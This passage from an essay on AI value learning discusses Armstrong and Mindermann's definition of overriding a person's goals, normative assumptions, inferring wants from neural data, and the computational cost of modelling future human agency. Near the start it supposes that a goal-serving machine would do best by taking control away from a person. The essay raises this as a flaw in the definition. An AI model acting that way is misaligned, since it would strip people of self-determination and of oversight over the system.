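Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an action *overrides* a person's goals if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves those goals badly. Whether an action fits this definition depends on which goals one has already attributed to her, so the same action can be interpreted as changing her or as defeating her. The definition also has no natural baseline, so an adviser who fails to make a client perfectly rational would count as overriding the client's goals. Because real people are not fully rational, a machine that only tried to serve a person's goals would do best by taking control away from her. Armstrong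 and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet include anything like self-determination.

### Breaking the tie

People judge one another's wants every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call them *normative assumptions*, because these include views about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Davidson had argued that nobody can attribute beliefs and wants to a person without assuming that she is largely reasonable. The theorem shows that without some such assumption, her behaviour is consistent with her wanting anything, and it supports Davidson on that point.

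Even the modest assumption that people usually get closer to what they want by trying rules out the perverse explanation. The stronger assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones gives definite estimates of what they want, but it fails when mistakes are systematic. Under that assumption, a man who relapses every time he tries to stop smoking would seem to have no real wish to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it promising to start by assuming that a person is nearly rational and then correct the assumption using data. In 2023 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before an observer using that model gets the person's goals wrong.

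Asking the client what she wants only gives us more behaviour to interpret. Her answers help only if we assume that she is usually sincere and knows what she wants. That assumption is usually reasonable for most people, but it is weakest when somebody has been trying to influence what she wants.

Evidence from inside a person could also decide between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he is playing as if he had them. She stays in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, judge from his confidence that he will win, and want to flatter him by losing. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could see from the code whether it estimates the odds from the cards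 or from Bob's manner, and whether it stays in when it expects to win or when it expects to lose.

However, the engineer has to know that the variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents that, and brain activity has no labels. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* proposes training computer programs to learn people's goals from their neural states as well as their behaviour. This would rule out many explanations that behaviour alone allows. A researcher would still have to assume which neural activity represents a want and which represents something else, such as a fear, and she would probably base that assumption on a comparison of brain scans with what people say and do.

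The theorem shows that knowing what people want depends on assumptions, which a formal definition of intent or usurpation has to take as inputs. It doesn't show that people's wants are unknowable or that there are no facts about them. Someone who applies the definition can state those assumptions and let others dispute them, just as she can state which methods an adviser may not use.

### Too many people and too many futures

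Even if we grant every assumption, the calculation may take too long. Mitelut and his co-authors want AI systems to evaluate how each action would affect people's future agency. They list questions they can't answer, including how many steps ahead a system should look, how many human capacities it should track, and how many people it should model. They admit that "a perfect solution may be intractable".

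The computation grows much faster with the number of people than with the number of months. If the client has three options each month, a year contains 3¹² = 531,441 possible sequences of choices. A Markov model avoids listing them all because it needs only a value for each state she could be in each month, so looking further ahead adds fairly little computation. But if each of ten people can be in any of three states, and each person's prospects depend on all the others, the model needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combined states. For a hundred people it needs about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which no computer could list.

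The example is exaggerated, since most people's choices affect only a few others, and a system could treat distant groups separately with some loss of accuracy. Mitelut and his co-authors also point out that people constantly judge how their actions will affect others and manage well enough without a complete model of society. But they think humanity won't be safe unless advanced AI systems carry out some version of the evaluation.

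One proposed shortcut is to use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, with the most fundamental rights ranked first. A system could then check an action against a few dozen articles instead of predicting everyone's future. This helps most with rights whose violation is easy to recognise, such as freedom from slavery or arbitrary arrest. It helps less with the right to hold opinions "without interference", because a system judging the adviser in case 5 would have to decide whether months of friendly conversation count as interference.
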